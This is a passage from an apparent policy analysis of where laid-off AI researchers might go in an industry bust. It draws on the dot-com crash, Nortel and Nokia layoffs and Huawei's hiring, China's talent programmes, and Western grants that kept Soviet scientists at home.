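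Banks and trading firms could take a good number of people too. JPMorgan has said it employs more than 2,000 AI specialists and data scientists, so a 10% increase would create about 200 jobs. Trading firms commonly offer machine-learning researchers base salaries of $200,000 to $300,000, plus bonuses that can exceed the salary. The biggest also have thousands of AI chips. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that had bought chips for trading. Trading firms often do well when prices swing, so some could be hiring while technology companies were cutting jobs. But they choose people for mathematical ability and discretion, and an evaluator who tests models for dangerous behaviour would find it harder to get hired than someone who writes fast code for chips.

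Start-ups hired many people who left labs during the boom. In July 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion before releasing a product. Such deals would be among the first to disappear in a bust. After the dot-com crash, annual American venture investment fell from about $100 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. A similar fall would still leave money for small companies.

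Some researchers could fund their own companies. Someone with $1 million left after a crash could support two or three people for a year if the company built on an open-weight model. Governments may also help. Britain's Budget gave an extra £140 million to its Sovereign AI Unit, which invests in British AI companies, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). That would be enough to invest £2 million in each of 70 small firms. If each firm hired four researchers from the labs, together they would employ 280, more than AISI, CAISSI and Ai2 could add between them.

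## Where laid-off technical staff went in earlier downturns

The closest precedent for a sudden oversupply of technical staff is the dot-com bust, when investors abandoned internet companies after a long boom. Payroll records cover the bust well, but they don't track people who left the state or country. The later collapses at Nortel and Nokia are more relevant to what a foreign rival gains, because Huawei opened a research office near each company while that company was laying off engineers.

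### Silicon Valley after 2000

The Nasdaq peaked in March 2000, but Silicon Valley's employers kept most of their staff into early 2001. High-tech employment then fell until 2004. *Crash and reboot* (Mann and Luo, 2010) uses official payroll data to put the loss at 140,400 jobs, or 25.8% of the total, about twice the rate in the rest of the country. Roughly 60% of the losses came in 2002. If an AI bust began in October 2026 and followed the same timetable, most of its layoffs would come between August 2028 and July 2029, though a lab without reserves would have to cut staff sooner.

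The region regained only 31,900 of those jobs by 2008. Mann and Luo explain that companies had learned to manage with fewer people by automating and outsourcing, and that when they hired again they favoured highly skilled research staff. Senior researchers benefited while everyone else lost out, and the heavy use of AI agents at today's labs could produce the same split.

Half of the Californians who worked in technology in 2000 had left the field by 2003, according to the Sphere Institute, a policy research firm near San Francisco that tracked about a million workers in the state through their payroll records. Nearly a quarter of the original group had jobs in other industries, often with pay cuts of 10% to 30%, and another 28% no longer appeared in the state's payroll records. Matloff (2004), in *finally, a truthful report out of Silicon Valley*, reposted the San Jose Mercury News article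 that reported these results.

The 28% includes the unemployed and the self-employed as well as people who left California. The study covered everyone in the industry, including those who never lost a job, so its figures don't measure the odds for someone who was laid off. It found that better-paid, more skilled workers were more likely to stay in technology, and that their wages rose by 8% to 14% during the bust.

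Some people who left technology took useful knowledge to nearby employers. *Thy Bust, My Boom*, by Bai, Li and Ma, uses US Census data to study non-technology firms in regions with heavy technology layoffs. These firms added staff, especially if they were small and young. Only some became more productive in the long run, mainly those that hired highly skilled people and also invested in technology for them to use. This supports the absorption view, but it also suggests that a bank or hospital that hired a pretraining researcher without buying computing power would gain little.

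### Foreign engineers who went home

In 2001 American and Indian newspapers ran many stories about programmers who had lost their jobs and flown home. India's software industry later claimed that tens of thousands of its people had returned. Such claims are hard to check because the United States keeps no good record of who leaves or why.

Tax records give a firmer measure for foreign citizens with American doctorates in science and engineering. Michael Finn, of the Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education, used these records to find out how many were still in the United States five years after graduating. Of the 1996 graduates, 96% of the Chinese and 86% of the Indians were still there in 2001. Among the 2002 graduates, who finished in the middle of the bust, the figures for 2007 were 92% and 81%.

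The share of Chinese graduates who left doubled, but only from 4% to 8%. Spread over five years, 8% is about 1.6% a year, close to the rate at which leading researchers moved to Chinese employers in the later Carnegie follow-up. China's fast economic growth, rather than the bust, may have caused this small increase. Finn's figures also include biologists as well as engineers, and they leave out the many programmers who had no doctorate and were probably quicker to leave.

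The bust affected arrivals much more than departures. Approvals of H-1B petitions for computer jobs fell by about 60%, from roughly 191,000 in fiscal year 2001 to 75,000 in fiscal year 2002. Taiwan had drawn many engineers home from Silicon Valley, but mostly in good years and with jobs waiting for them.

### How quickly boom-time skills lost value

Researchers laid off in an AI bust might find that their experience soon lost its value. Hombert and Matray (2019), in *Technology Boom, Labor Reallocation, and Human Capital Depreciation*, followed skilled French workers who took their first full-time job between 1998 and 2001, when the share of such newcomers starting in information and communication technology nearly doubled. They compared those who started in that sector with people of the same sex, age and broad occupation who started elsewhere in the same years. The technology workers earned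 5% more at first but 6% less by 2015, and over fifteen years they had lost about €18,000 each.

The 6% gap could have arisen because the boom attracted weaker recruits, because demand for technology workers stayed low after the crash, or because the skills people learned in the boom went out of date. To test these explanations, Hombert and Matray looked at two other groups. People who joined the sector in 1994 to 1996, before the boom, ended up with the same gap, which counts against weaker recruits as the cause. People who joined in 2003 to 2005 soon caught up with their peers in other sectors, which counts against low demand. That leaves obsolete skills, which fits the finding that scientists and engineers fell behind but managers did not.

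Losing a job explained almost none of the gap. A later version of the paper, *Innovation Booms, Easy Financing, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Hombert and Matray, 2026), again attributes the losses to obsolescence and not to the bust. It adds that investors had put a disproportionate share of their money into the firms whose workers later lost the most productivity.

The study covers young people in their first jobs, and its records drop anyone who moved abroad, so it can't measure emigration. But if AI skills age in a similar way, a rival would have reason to hire displaced researchers quickly, because someone who lived on savings for two years would have less to offer afterward.

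### Who leaves a failing company first

The evidence above covers people who stayed until the crash or entered the industry around it, but many of the most capable employees may leave earlier. *Talent in Distressed Firms* (Baghai, Silva and colleagues, 2021) links payroll records to assessments for Sweden's military service. Until 2010, nearly all Swedish men took a reasoning test at around 18 and had an interview with a psychologist, who graded qualities such as persistence and initiative. The study defines each firm's top talent as the men whose scores were in the firm's top 5%.

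Baghai and colleagues compared 2,448 firms that went bankrupt between 2003 and 2011 with similar firms that did not. In the last three years before a bankruptcy, an ordinary worker's chance of leaving in a given year rose by about 6 percentage points relative to the comparison firms, while a top scorer's rose by about 10. They describe the most talented workers as 65% more likely to leave than the average worker.

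The firms were probably not just dismissing expensive people. The study did not count anyone who then claimed unemployment benefit as having left. Swedish law also makes most employers lay off their newest staff first, and the top scorers often left before their turn would have come.

Another test separated the effect of a shortage of money from that of a shortage of customers. When the Swedish krona rose sharply, exporters earned less from the same foreign sales, whether or not they had borrowed. Talented staff became much more likely to leave heavily indebted exporters than other exporters. This suggests that AI researchers would watch their lab's ability to pay its debts and computing bills as closely as the quality of its models.

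If frontier labs followed this pattern, some of their best people would leave months or years before any layoff. They would still have a salary, a valid visa and time to compare offers, so most could stay in the West if they wanted to. But a Chinese recruiter could also approach them during that time, and a government that waited for a layoff announcement would be too late to make a counter-offer.

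The Swedish firms were far smaller than OpenAI. Half had 18 employees or fewer, so the "top 5%" was often one man. Their staff could also move to healthy competitors, but an industry-wide bust would leave fewer of those. Unvested shares might keep some researchers from leaving, though not if the shares had already lost most of their value.

### Nortel's engineers and Huawei in Ottawa

Nortel made telephone and internet equipment and was for a time Canada's most valuable company. At its peak in 2000 it had about 95,000 employees, roughly 16,000 of them around Ottawa, where it did much of its research. It cut more than half its workforce after the dot-com crash and filed for bankruptcy in January 2009.

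Most of the remaining employees in the company's valuable businesses went with those businesses to new owners. Ericsson, the Swedish equipment maker, paid $1.13 billion for much of the wireless business and agreed to take about 2,500 employees. The American company Ciena bought the optical business and promised jobs to at least 2,000. Not all of them were in Ottawa, but many who were could keep the same colleagues and stay in the same house.

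Huawei hired far fewer. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2020 that the company took on about 20 Nortel scientists who had been doing early research for 5G mobile networks. Wen Tong, who had led wireless research at Nortel, and his colleague Peiying Zhu joined in 2009. Neither had to move to China, because Huawei was setting up a research centre in Ottawa.

Tong became chief technology officer of Huawei's wireless business and led much of its work on 5G. That work produced a practical version of polar codes, which add extra bits to a signal so that the receiver can repair errors. Erdal Arıkan, a professor in Turkey, had invented the codes and published the mathematics, so any company could have used them. Huawei's researchers spent years making them fast enough for phones. In 2016 the industry's standards body chose polar codes for the channels that carry 5G's control messages, and a competing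 type of code for the data.

Ericsson and Ciena committed to taking more than 200 times as many people as Huawei reportedly hired from the 5G group, yet people still write about Huawei's small group. An absorption rate of 99% would not have reassured a Canadian official who cared about 5G. But Huawei already employed thousands of wireless engineers and could afford a long research programme, so nobody can say how much later its 5G work would have come without the Canadians.

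Nortel also lost knowledge through hacking. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2012 that hackers who appeared to be working from China had access to the company's network for almost a decade, using passwords stolen from executives. No public evidence connects them to Huawei, which has denied any involvement. But the theft makes it harder to tell from Nortel's case how much knowledge people carry in their heads.

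### Nokia's cuts and Huawei in Helsinki

Nokia's mobile-phone business collapsed after Apple and Google changed the market. When Nokia began closing sites in 2011, it set up a programme called Bridge to help the people it was dismissing find another job inside or outside Nokia, retrain, or start a company. Founders could apply for grants of up to €25,000 each and pool them with colleagues.

Sandra Sucher and Shalene Gupta described the results of Nokia's Bridge programme in Harvard Business Review in 2018. The programme covered about 18,000 employees in 13 countries and cost €50 million, or roughly €2,800 a person. On the day their jobs ended, 60% of them knew what they would do next. Participants started about 1,000 businesses. In Finland, about 500 of the roughly 5,000 participants founded some 400 companies. Most of these were small, and Nokia had reasons to publicise the successes, but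 the programme gave people an alternative to taking the first foreign offer.

Huawei announced its Helsinki research centre in December 2012. It planned to spend €70 million over five years, starting with about 30 staff and growing to 100. The centre worked on smartphone software and design, which Nokia's former employees knew well. Even if Huawei had filled all 100 posts from the Finnish Bridge group, it would have hired only 2% of that group. Huawei later added a site in Tampere, where Nokia had developed its phone cameras, and hired camera specialists there. Huawei's phones went on to win praise for their cameras, but the company was also working with the German camera maker Leica and had large teams in China.

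A group of Nokia engineers founded Jolla, the best-known Bridge company, in 2011 to continue work on a phone operating system that Nokia had dropped. Jolla struggled to sell phones, and its most important customer was in Russia, where officials wanted an alternative to American software. In 2018 Rostelecom, Russia's state-controlled telecoms company, became a major shareholder, and Russian developers turned the system into one called Aurora. Jolla's managers bought the business out of a court-supervised restructuring in 2023. Through Rostelecom, a foreign state had obtained the work of laid-off engineers without hiring or relocating them, by investing in a start-up that had trouble raising money elsewhere.

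Microsoft took over most of Nokia's phone business in April 2014, including about 4,700 employees in Finland. It announced cuts of up to 1,100 Finnish jobs that July, up to 2,300 in 2015 and up to 1,350 in 2016, in total about as many jobs as it had acquired. Similarly, if a rich company bought a failed AI lab, the lab's researchers might still be laid off within about two years.

### The cuts at Meta and Amazon

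AI researchers have already been through layoffs, though not yet in a bust. On 22 October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from its superintelligence division, which had more than 3,000 people. The cuts affected FAIR, its long-standing research laboratory, as well as product and infrastructure teams. Meta spared the small group of expensive recent recruits who were building its next flagship model, and it encouraged the people it laid off to apply for other jobs in the company.

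Nobody has published a count of where the 600 went. The best-known of them is Yuandong Tian, a research director who had spent about a decade at Meta. The talent studies would count him as a Chinese-origin researcher because he took his first degree at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Within about three months, he wrote that he had become a co-founder of a start-up. His case is weak evidence about where the others went, especially because people who find good jobs are more likely to announce them.

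Some of Meta's most prominent researchers left without being laid off. Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, resigned in the spring before the cuts and joined Cohere, a Canadian AI company. Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced his departure the month after the cuts and started a company in Paris that attracted other former Meta researchers and raised about $1 billion. Neither went to a Chinese employer. But investors were still eager to fund new AI companies, and in a bust LeCun's colleagues might have had no such company to join.

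On 22 July 2026, Amazon cut jobs in what it calls its artificial general intelligence (AGI) organisation, which builds its Nova models. Amazon said it was "sharpening our focus" on what mattered most to customers (Millward, *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, 2026). It would not say how many people it had dismissed or from which teams, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon Layoffs Continue* (2026).

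Outlook Business' *After January's Mass Layoffs, Amazon's Job Cuts Now Hit Its AGI Team*, citing Reuters, reports that employees in two units, AGI data services and AGI information, wrote on online forums that they had lost their jobs. The investor site Barchart's *AMZN Stock Layoffs* (2026) says the cuts also included people who worked on post-training (the stage after pretraining) and on adapting models for customers. If that is right, many of those laid off had hands-on capability knowledge, although not everyone who manages data is a researcher. Peter DeSantis, who runs the group, has acknowledged that Amazon's models are not yet at the frontier for the hardest work, so a leading Chinese lab might have less to learn from these staff than from a team at Anthropic.

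Senior people had again left first. Outlook Business reports that Rohit Prasad, who oversaw Amazon's AGI work, left at the end of 2025, and that David Luan, who headed its AGI laboratory, left in February. The order fits the Swedish findings, but the cause may differ, because Amazon was in no danger of bankruptcy and had reorganised the group under DeSantis in December.

There are no reports of where the people Amazon cut in July have gone, and for some of the foreign staff it may be too early to know. Amazon gave its US employees 90 days of pay and benefits. If they stayed employed for those 90 days, their jobs ended around 20 October and the grace period for H-1B holders ran until about 19 December.

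### What has changed since those downturns

The most important change is in China. A chip designer who lost her job in San Jose in 2001 would have found few employers in Shanghai doing comparable work, and almost none offering comparable pay. By 2009 Huawei was a serious competitor, but it still went to Ottawa to hire the people it wanted. Today a displaced researcher could do frontier work in Beijing or Hangzhou, and the best-known could earn close to an American salary there, so Finn's figures from the dot-com years probably understate how many would go now.

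Until 2017, H-1B workers in the United States had no general grace period after losing a job, so someone laid off in 2001 was in principle out of status at once. They now get 60 days, at least until the government abolishes the grace period. But green cards have become harder to get. For most of the period from 2001 to 2004, there was no queue for employment-based green cards. An engineer born in China now typically waits several years for one, and an engineer born in India much longer. More of today's foreign researchers would therefore lack permanent residence if they were laid off.

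Chinese companies would also find it harder to repeat what Huawei did in Ottawa and Helsinki. In May 2019 the United States put Huawei on a list of companies that American firms may not supply without a licence. Two months later Huawei's American research arm, Futurewei, dismissed about 600 of its 850 staff because the rules prevented them from sharing much of their work with the parent company. A Chinese AI lab that opened a San Francisco office to hire people from a bankrupt competitor would attract officials' attention within days, and its new employees would not know how long the office would stay open.

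Remote work offers a partial way around this. An AI researcher can run experiments on a distant cluster from a laptop, while Nortel's wireless researchers needed radio equipment. A Chinese company could in theory employ a laid-off researcher at home in California, but it would have to give her access to its code and training runs over the internet, and the US government might want to see them.

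## What returnee programmes and the rescue of Soviet science achieved

Huawei used its own money to hire engineers in Ottawa and Helsinki. A Chinese AI company recruiting after an investment bust could also draw on public money, because China's national and local governments have been paying researchers to come home for about two decades. In the 1990s, Western donors instead paid Soviet scientists to stay where they were. Studies of both policies give some idea of who changes their plans when offered money.

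### How a returnee programme works

The youth branch of China's Thousand Talents plan is the best documented of these programmes. *Bootstrapping Science* (Ash, Cai and colleagues, 2022, preliminary draft) describes its rules. Candidates had to be under 40, hold a research post at a respected university, institute or company abroad, and be free to work full-time in China. Officially they also needed a foreign doctorate, but 39% of the recruits had earned theirs in China and gone abroad afterwards. The Chinese university or institute that wanted to hire a candidate applied on their behalf. Experts then reviewed the application, and government officials made the final decision. Successful candidates received 500,000 yuan (about $75,000) for themselves and could apply for another 1 million to 3 million yuan for research.

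Between 2011 and 2017 the programme had 16,190 applicants and selected 3,589. Of those selected, 506, or about one in seven, did not take up the post, even though a prospective employer had already applied on their behalf.

Other levels of government add their own offers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has found 43 national talent programmes and more than 200 below the national level. Shanghai's Minhang district gives its top category of recruits up to 5 million yuan ($688,000) towards a home, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Minhang launches 'Chunshen' Talent Plan 5.0 with stronger youth support* (2025). It also lets leading employers certify who counts as talent, which should make the subsidy quicker to arrange. For Putuo, another Shanghai district, Shanghai Municipal Government's *Putuo rolls out new measures to attract and support talent* (2026) lists housing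 subsidies of up to 1 million yuan for senior hires, and 100,000 yuan for anyone who has returned from a foreign postdoctoral post within the past year.

In 2010, according to Zweig and Kang (2020), Thousand Talents added a part-time option that let senior scientists hold posts in China and abroad at once. The National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) cites a sample of 501 early participants, 73.5% of whom were part-time. The US government worried more about part-time participants than about permanent returnees, because someone who goes back and forth can bring new knowledge every year.

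A laid-off researcher no longer has access to her lab, so if she took a part-time post in China, she could pass on only what she remembered, unless she had also joined another Western lab. The post might also hurt her chances at an American university, because a 2022 law requires federal agencies to bar members of certain foreign talent programmes from the research they fund.

### From Thousand Talents to the K visa

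The Chinese Communist Party created Thousand Talents in 2008 to bring back researchers who had settled in North America and Britain. By Ash and colleagues' count, it has attracted more than 7,600 scientists, most of them Chinese citizens. Nearly all the programme's youth recruits took academic jobs. CSET's *Youth Thousand Talents Plan and China's Military* found that a clear majority of them had offers from leading civilian universities, while about 300, or 8%, had offers from 11 institutions that belong to the military or have close ties to it.

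American investigations of participants, some of them under the China Initiative, made the plan a liability, and China stopped promoting it. In 2019 the science ministry absorbed it, and the government stopped publishing the names of those it selected. A less visible programme called Qiming took over much of its work. Qiming typically pays a signing bonus of 3 million to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and helps recruits buy a home, three people told Reuters (Taipei Times, 2023).

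Such a bonus would matter little to a star who could earn 20 million yuan a year at a Chinese technology company, but it could double the first-year income of someone offered 2 million to 3 million yuan for a technical management job. Public money would therefore make the most difference to the mid-level engineers whom Chinese companies have had the least reason to pursue.

Younger researchers can apply, again through a Chinese employer, to a national science foundation fund that has offered 1 million to 3 million yuan since 2021. Applicants normally need three years of work abroad after their doctorate, which would exclude some of the frontier labs' newest staff.

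Chinese citizens do not need a visa to go home. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young foreigners in science and technology. Applicants need a degree in a scientific or technical subject from a well-known university or research institute, or a post at one, but they do not need a Chinese employer to sponsor them. A laid-off Indian researcher could go to Shanghai and look for work there, whereas she would have only 60 days to find work in San Francisco. When the visa took effect, however, it was unclear from the rules whether holders could take an ordinary job without a separate permit. The K visa might also help people born in China who have become American citizens, because China does not recognise dual nationality and treats them as foreigners.

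China still struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers, but students may be easier to attract. Academics told AFP that China was becoming popular with foreigners at the start of their careers, including some the government had never tried to recruit. One of them, an AI doctoral student from Tunisia, was impressed by the scale of research in Shanghai, according to Space Daily.

More than a dozen well-known scientists of Chinese origin left prestigious American posts for top jobs in China in the first eight months of 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). It is hard to credit the talent programmes for this, because the article also mentions uncertain American research funding, American scrutiny of people with ties to China, and larger Chinese research budgets, all of which would have encouraged people to move even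 without a signing bonus.

### Who accepted an offer and who declined

The main study of the youth programme, by Dongbo Shi, Weichen Liu and Yanbo Wang (*Science*, 2023), examined its first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013. It compared 339 scientists who accepted and spent at least five years in China with 73 who declined and stayed abroad, according to Times Higher Education's *China's Young Thousand Talents fails to attract 'top' scientists* (2023). The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the study, *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, gives the number who accepted as 399, but its results otherwise match.

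| Before returning to China or declining | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The people who accepted were good scientists. More than half had doctorates from one of the world's top 100 programmes, and as a group they ranked at about the 15th percentile from the top among early-career researchers in America with Chinese surnames, compared with about the 10th for those who declined. The two groups differed much more in their jobs. Most of those who accepted were postdoctoral researchers or research fellows working in someone else's laboratory, while nearly all of those who declined already had a faculty post. Wang told Times Higher Education that the offer appealed most to people who could lead their own research but lacked the money. Top researchers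 also preferred the West because administrators interfered less there, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's return incentive scheme lures young scientists*.

Shi, Liu and Wang then asked whether going back had helped the returnees' work. They matched each returnee with a scientist who had stayed in academia abroad, because the people who had declined were already ahead of the returnees. Each pair had attended the same doctoral institution in the same field at about the same time, and had similar early records of publications and citations (HKU Business School, 2023).

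After they moved, the returnees published 27% more papers than their matched peers, and the gain held in high-impact journals. They had slightly fewer papers as first author, usually the person who did most of the work, but 144% more as last author, who in most sciences is the head of the laboratory.

Most of the returnees' advantage came from generous start-up grants and a large supply of students. They had 2.4 times as many last-author papers as their peers, but only 1.4 times as many when the study controlled for funding and team size. With those controls, they barely outperformed their peers in total publications. The gains were largest in chemistry and the life sciences, where a scientist needs expensive equipment and many assistants, and went mainly to good scientists just below the top rank.

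The study probably makes the programme look slightly better than it was, because it leaves out anyone who returned and gave up within five years. Matching researchers on past papers also doesn't account for differences in ambition. But neither limitation affects the main finding, that people without a laboratory of their own accepted and people with one declined.

A layoff would move people from the second group into the first. A researcher who lost her team at a frontier lab would be in much the same position as the postdocs who accepted offers, but with a stronger record and probably more savings. If she behaved as they did, Chinese programmes would attract better people in a bust than they have in ordinary years. To keep her productive, a Chinese employer would have to replace the resources she had lost, mostly computing power. The largest youth grant is 3 million yuan, about what Anthropic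 spent on computing and infrastructure every 11 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so only a company or a major state laboratory could offer her enough.

### What the returnees' colleagues gained

Ash and colleagues evaluated the same youth programme, covering recruits up to 2017, and found results less favourable to the returnees. Recruits published less than similar scholars who had not joined for about three years after moving, then caught up, so the effect over six years was roughly zero. The two studies may disagree because they used different cohorts and matched people in different ways. Three slow years would be a serious loss in AI, because much of what a newcomer knew would be out of date by then. A recruit who joined a company with a working cluster might settle in faster than a professor who had to build a laboratory.

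In the long run, scholars in departments that received a recruit each published about 0.6 more papers than comparable scholars elsewhere. Ash and colleagues think this came from knowledge rather than money, for three reasons. These scholars' papers did not acknowledge more grants than before. The effect was larger in big departments, where extra money would have been spread more thinly. And the effect came from recruits with foreign doctorates, who presumably knew more that was new to their departments. Most of the additional papers appeared in good journals outside the top tenth.

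Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern on a much larger scale in a working paper summarised in *China’s Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions. They used more than 600,000 papers published in elite journals between 2003 and 2022 to track scientists with names suggesting Chinese ethnicity whose affiliation changed from a foreign institution to a Chinese one. The number of returnees rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, and more than half came from the United States. Over the period, strong performers became more likely to return relative to weaker ones, and chemists accounted for almost all of that change.

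Ru and colleagues studied scientists in China who worked with a returnee for the first time. The quality of their research, judged by citations, rose by about 8% that year and 15% within three years. These scientists already had foreign co-authors before then, so foreign contact alone doesn't explain the gain.

The study also links each additional returnee at a typical institution to a 17% improvement among scientists there who had never worked with a returnee. That is surprisingly large for one person. The analysis allowed for how strong the institution already was, but a university that hires from abroad may also be buying better equipment and recruiting better students, which could explain some of the 17%. The benefits were concentrated in chemistry and physics, and weak or absent in the life sciences. Ru and colleagues suggest that some research environments make better use of returnees,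 but they did not test this.

The journals studied don't include the computer-science conferences where most AI research appears, so the percentages don't carry over to AI. The studies of colleagues are still evidence against the strongest version of the limited portability view, because the recruits' new colleagues improved even though the recruits had left their old laboratories. The effect may be smaller at Chinese AI companies, which already have thousands of engineers who read papers from abroad, than at universities, where professors publish openly and train students.

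### Taiwan's commuting engineers

Chinese returnees keep some of their foreign ties. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of China's Science System* (Cao, Baas and colleagues, 2019) found that they went on publishing with researchers in the countries they had left. Taiwanese returnees' ties went further, and AnnaLee Saxenian based much of her argument about brain circulation on them.

For decades, most Taiwanese engineers who went to America for graduate school stayed there. In 1980 Taiwan opened a science park at Hsinchu with tax breaks, housing and, soon afterwards, a bilingual school for returning families. The park was next to a public research institute that had already learned to make chips under licence from the American company RCA. By the end of the 1990s, Saxenian found, engineers educated in the United States had started about 40% of the companies in the park. Many kept a house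 or an office in California and flew back and forth so often that Taiwanese people nicknamed them astronauts. One of her examples, Miin Wu, worked for several Silicon Valley chip companies before founding Macronix in Hsinchu in 1989. He started it with about 30 experienced engineers, most of them recruited in California, where he kept a design office.

California and Taiwan both gained because Californian firms designed chips and Taiwanese firms manufactured them, so an engineer who understood both sides was useful to both. American and Chinese AI labs, by contrast, do much the same work and compete for many of the same customers. Taiwan was also an American security partner, so the US government had little reason to stop an engineer from spending alternate months in Hsinchu. A researcher who tried to split her year between OpenAI and DeepSeek today would lose at least one of the jobs.

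Saxenian relied heavily on interviews with engineers and founders, which show how the connections worked but not how each region would have done without them. She also gives as much weight to employers as to returnees. Morris Chang spent 25 years at Texas Instruments before Taiwan's government recruited him to run the public research institute in 1985. He founded the chipmaker TSMC two years later, with the government as its largest shareholder and engineers from the institute as its first staff. Without that support, his experience would have been much less useful to Taiwan.

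### Paying Soviet scientists to stay

The Soviet Union had about as many scientists as the United States. After it collapsed in 1991, state funding for science fell by 75% in three years, and some researchers went months without a salary. Western governments feared that people who had designed nuclear, chemical or biological weapons would sell their skills to countries such as Iran or North Korea.

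The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed in 1992 to create the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which began funding projects in 1994. Weapons scientists proposed civilian research, such as work on vaccines or nuclear waste, and foreign governments chose which projects to fund. The centre paid the scientists tax-free, and it paid them directly so that institute directors could not take the money. The scientists generally kept their old jobs. Tens of thousands took part before Russia withdrew in 2015 and the centre moved to Kazakhstan.

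Deborah Ball, a security analyst at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, and the sociologist Theodore Gerber tested whether this kind of help made a difference. For *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), they surveyed more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes. About a fifth said they would consider working in Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea. The share was 12% among those who had received Western grants and 25% among those who had not, according to *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue*, the Wilson Center's summary of a lecture by Ball. Scientists with only Russian grants were more willing to go than those with Western ones.

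The gap may overstate the effect of the grants, because they were not awarded at random. A physicist who could win a Western grant probably already had Western friends and better prospects. The best comparison would be with people who applied and failed, but they made up only 12% of the sample, or about 70 people. Half the sample had a grant, and the other 38% had never applied for one. Russia's nuclear ministry also refused access to its institutes, so the survey missed many of the scientists who caused the most concern. The programme under evaluation paid for the survey. Finally, scientists who told an interviewer they would consider a job in Iran would not necessarily have moved there.

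The economist Ina Ganguli found better evidence in a programme that the financier George Soros set up for civilian scientists. In 1993 his foundation offered $500, about a year's salary, to any scientist in the former Soviet Union who had published three articles in leading journals since 1988 and met a few simple conditions. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2011) compares scientists whose first qualifying article came out in 1988 with those who just missed the cutoff because theirs came out in 1987. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so later differences between them were probably due to the grant.

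For scientists near the cutoff, the grant added about 1.9 papers between 1994 and 1997 to the 1.7 they would otherwise have published. It raised the share still publishing between 1998 and 2002 by 40 percentage points, from a base of 50%. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version of the study, again found that the grants more than doubled publications near the cutoff and had lasting effects. In the earlier version, the effect on staying in science appeared only outside Moscow, where scientists had fewer other jobs and sources of funding.

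The $500 grant had no clear overall effect on emigration. In Moscow it reduced emigration by 32 percentage points among scientists who were still publishing, perhaps because they had the contacts and embassies they needed to leave, and the money let them delay leaving. A second method, which used a smaller sample, did not confirm the Moscow result. About 2,000 leading scientists received another $1,000 for their research teams, which seems to have made them more likely to emigrate. Ganguli suggests that the money kept them productive for long enough to find a job abroad.

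Most Soviet scientists who emigrated went to rich, open countries. Close to 10,000 Russian scientists and engineers moved to the United States in the 1990s, according to Ganguli (2014). Ganguli's *Who Leaves and Who Stays* found, in a sample of more than 15,000 scientists, that those who emigrated were younger and more productive than those who stayed. Dezhina and Graham (2002) report that thousands more left science altogether.

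Very few Soviet weapons scientists are known to have gone to the countries Western governments feared they would, but those few may have mattered. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency reported strong indications that a foreign expert, who had spent much of his career in his own country's nuclear weapons programme, had helped Iran develop an explosive system between about 1996 and 2002. Journalists identified him as a Ukrainian who specialised in using explosives to make tiny diamonds. He denied helping Iran build a weapon.

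### Would it work for AI researchers?

Soros's 26,000 or so individual grants cost about $13 million. Paying 3,000 displaced researchers Anthropic's average cash cost of $450,000 for a year would cost about $1.35 billion, with much of it going to people who already had savings or a job offer from a bank. Soviet scientists took $500 to stay in research because many had no other way to live on a scientist's income. Laid-off AI researchers are more like the scientists in Moscow, who had other options and whose decision to stay in science did not depend on the grant.

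The destinations differ too. Iran and North Korea offered Soviet physicists isolation and often poor equipment. Beijing has frontier labs, and many Chinese-origin researchers also have parents and old friends there. Ball found that Russian scientists had a strong sense of duty to their country, which would have kept some at home. The same feeling could draw a Chinese citizen in California back to China.

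Soviet scientists who stayed were also in their own country, whereas a foreign researcher in San Francisco needs a new visa sponsor within 60 days of losing her job, and cash alone would not give her one. A university fellowship with access to chips would suit her better, because the university could sponsor her visa. Suppose each fellowship cost $1 million a year in pay and computing, and every one of the 1,050 Chinese-origin researchers in the earlier example received one. If 105 of them would otherwise have gone to China and the fellowships kept them all, the programme would cost $10 million a year for each departure it prevented. If all 3,000 researchers received fellowships to prevent the same 105 departures, that figure would rise to nearly $29 million. A government could spend less by choosing people with rare knowledge, but it would first have to identify them.

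Soros's foundation avoided that problem by using a rule that anyone could check, based on counting publications, and it paid the grants within four months of announcing them. That rule would be a poor test for frontier researchers, because their employers keep much of their work secret. Four months would also be too slow for someone with 60 days, so a fellowship programme would need its money, host universities and rules in place before the layoffs began.

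## What capability knowledge a researcher can carry

A government trying to identify people with rare knowledge would have to work out what each could give a new employer. A laid-off researcher can offer only what she remembers and has learned to do. Sociologists have studied how this kind of knowledge spreads, mainly by following laboratories that tried to copy one another's work.

### Copying a laser and a bomb

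In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that worked at much higher pressure than earlier ones. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The device was small and fairly cheap, and anyone who had built the simplest version could build another in a few days. Several scientists had tried to build one using written sources alone, but Collins met nobody who had succeeded. The laboratories with working lasers had visited or telephoned a laboratory that already had one, or had taken on someone from it. Four of the 12 transfers of knowledge he mapped involved a person making a long-term move.

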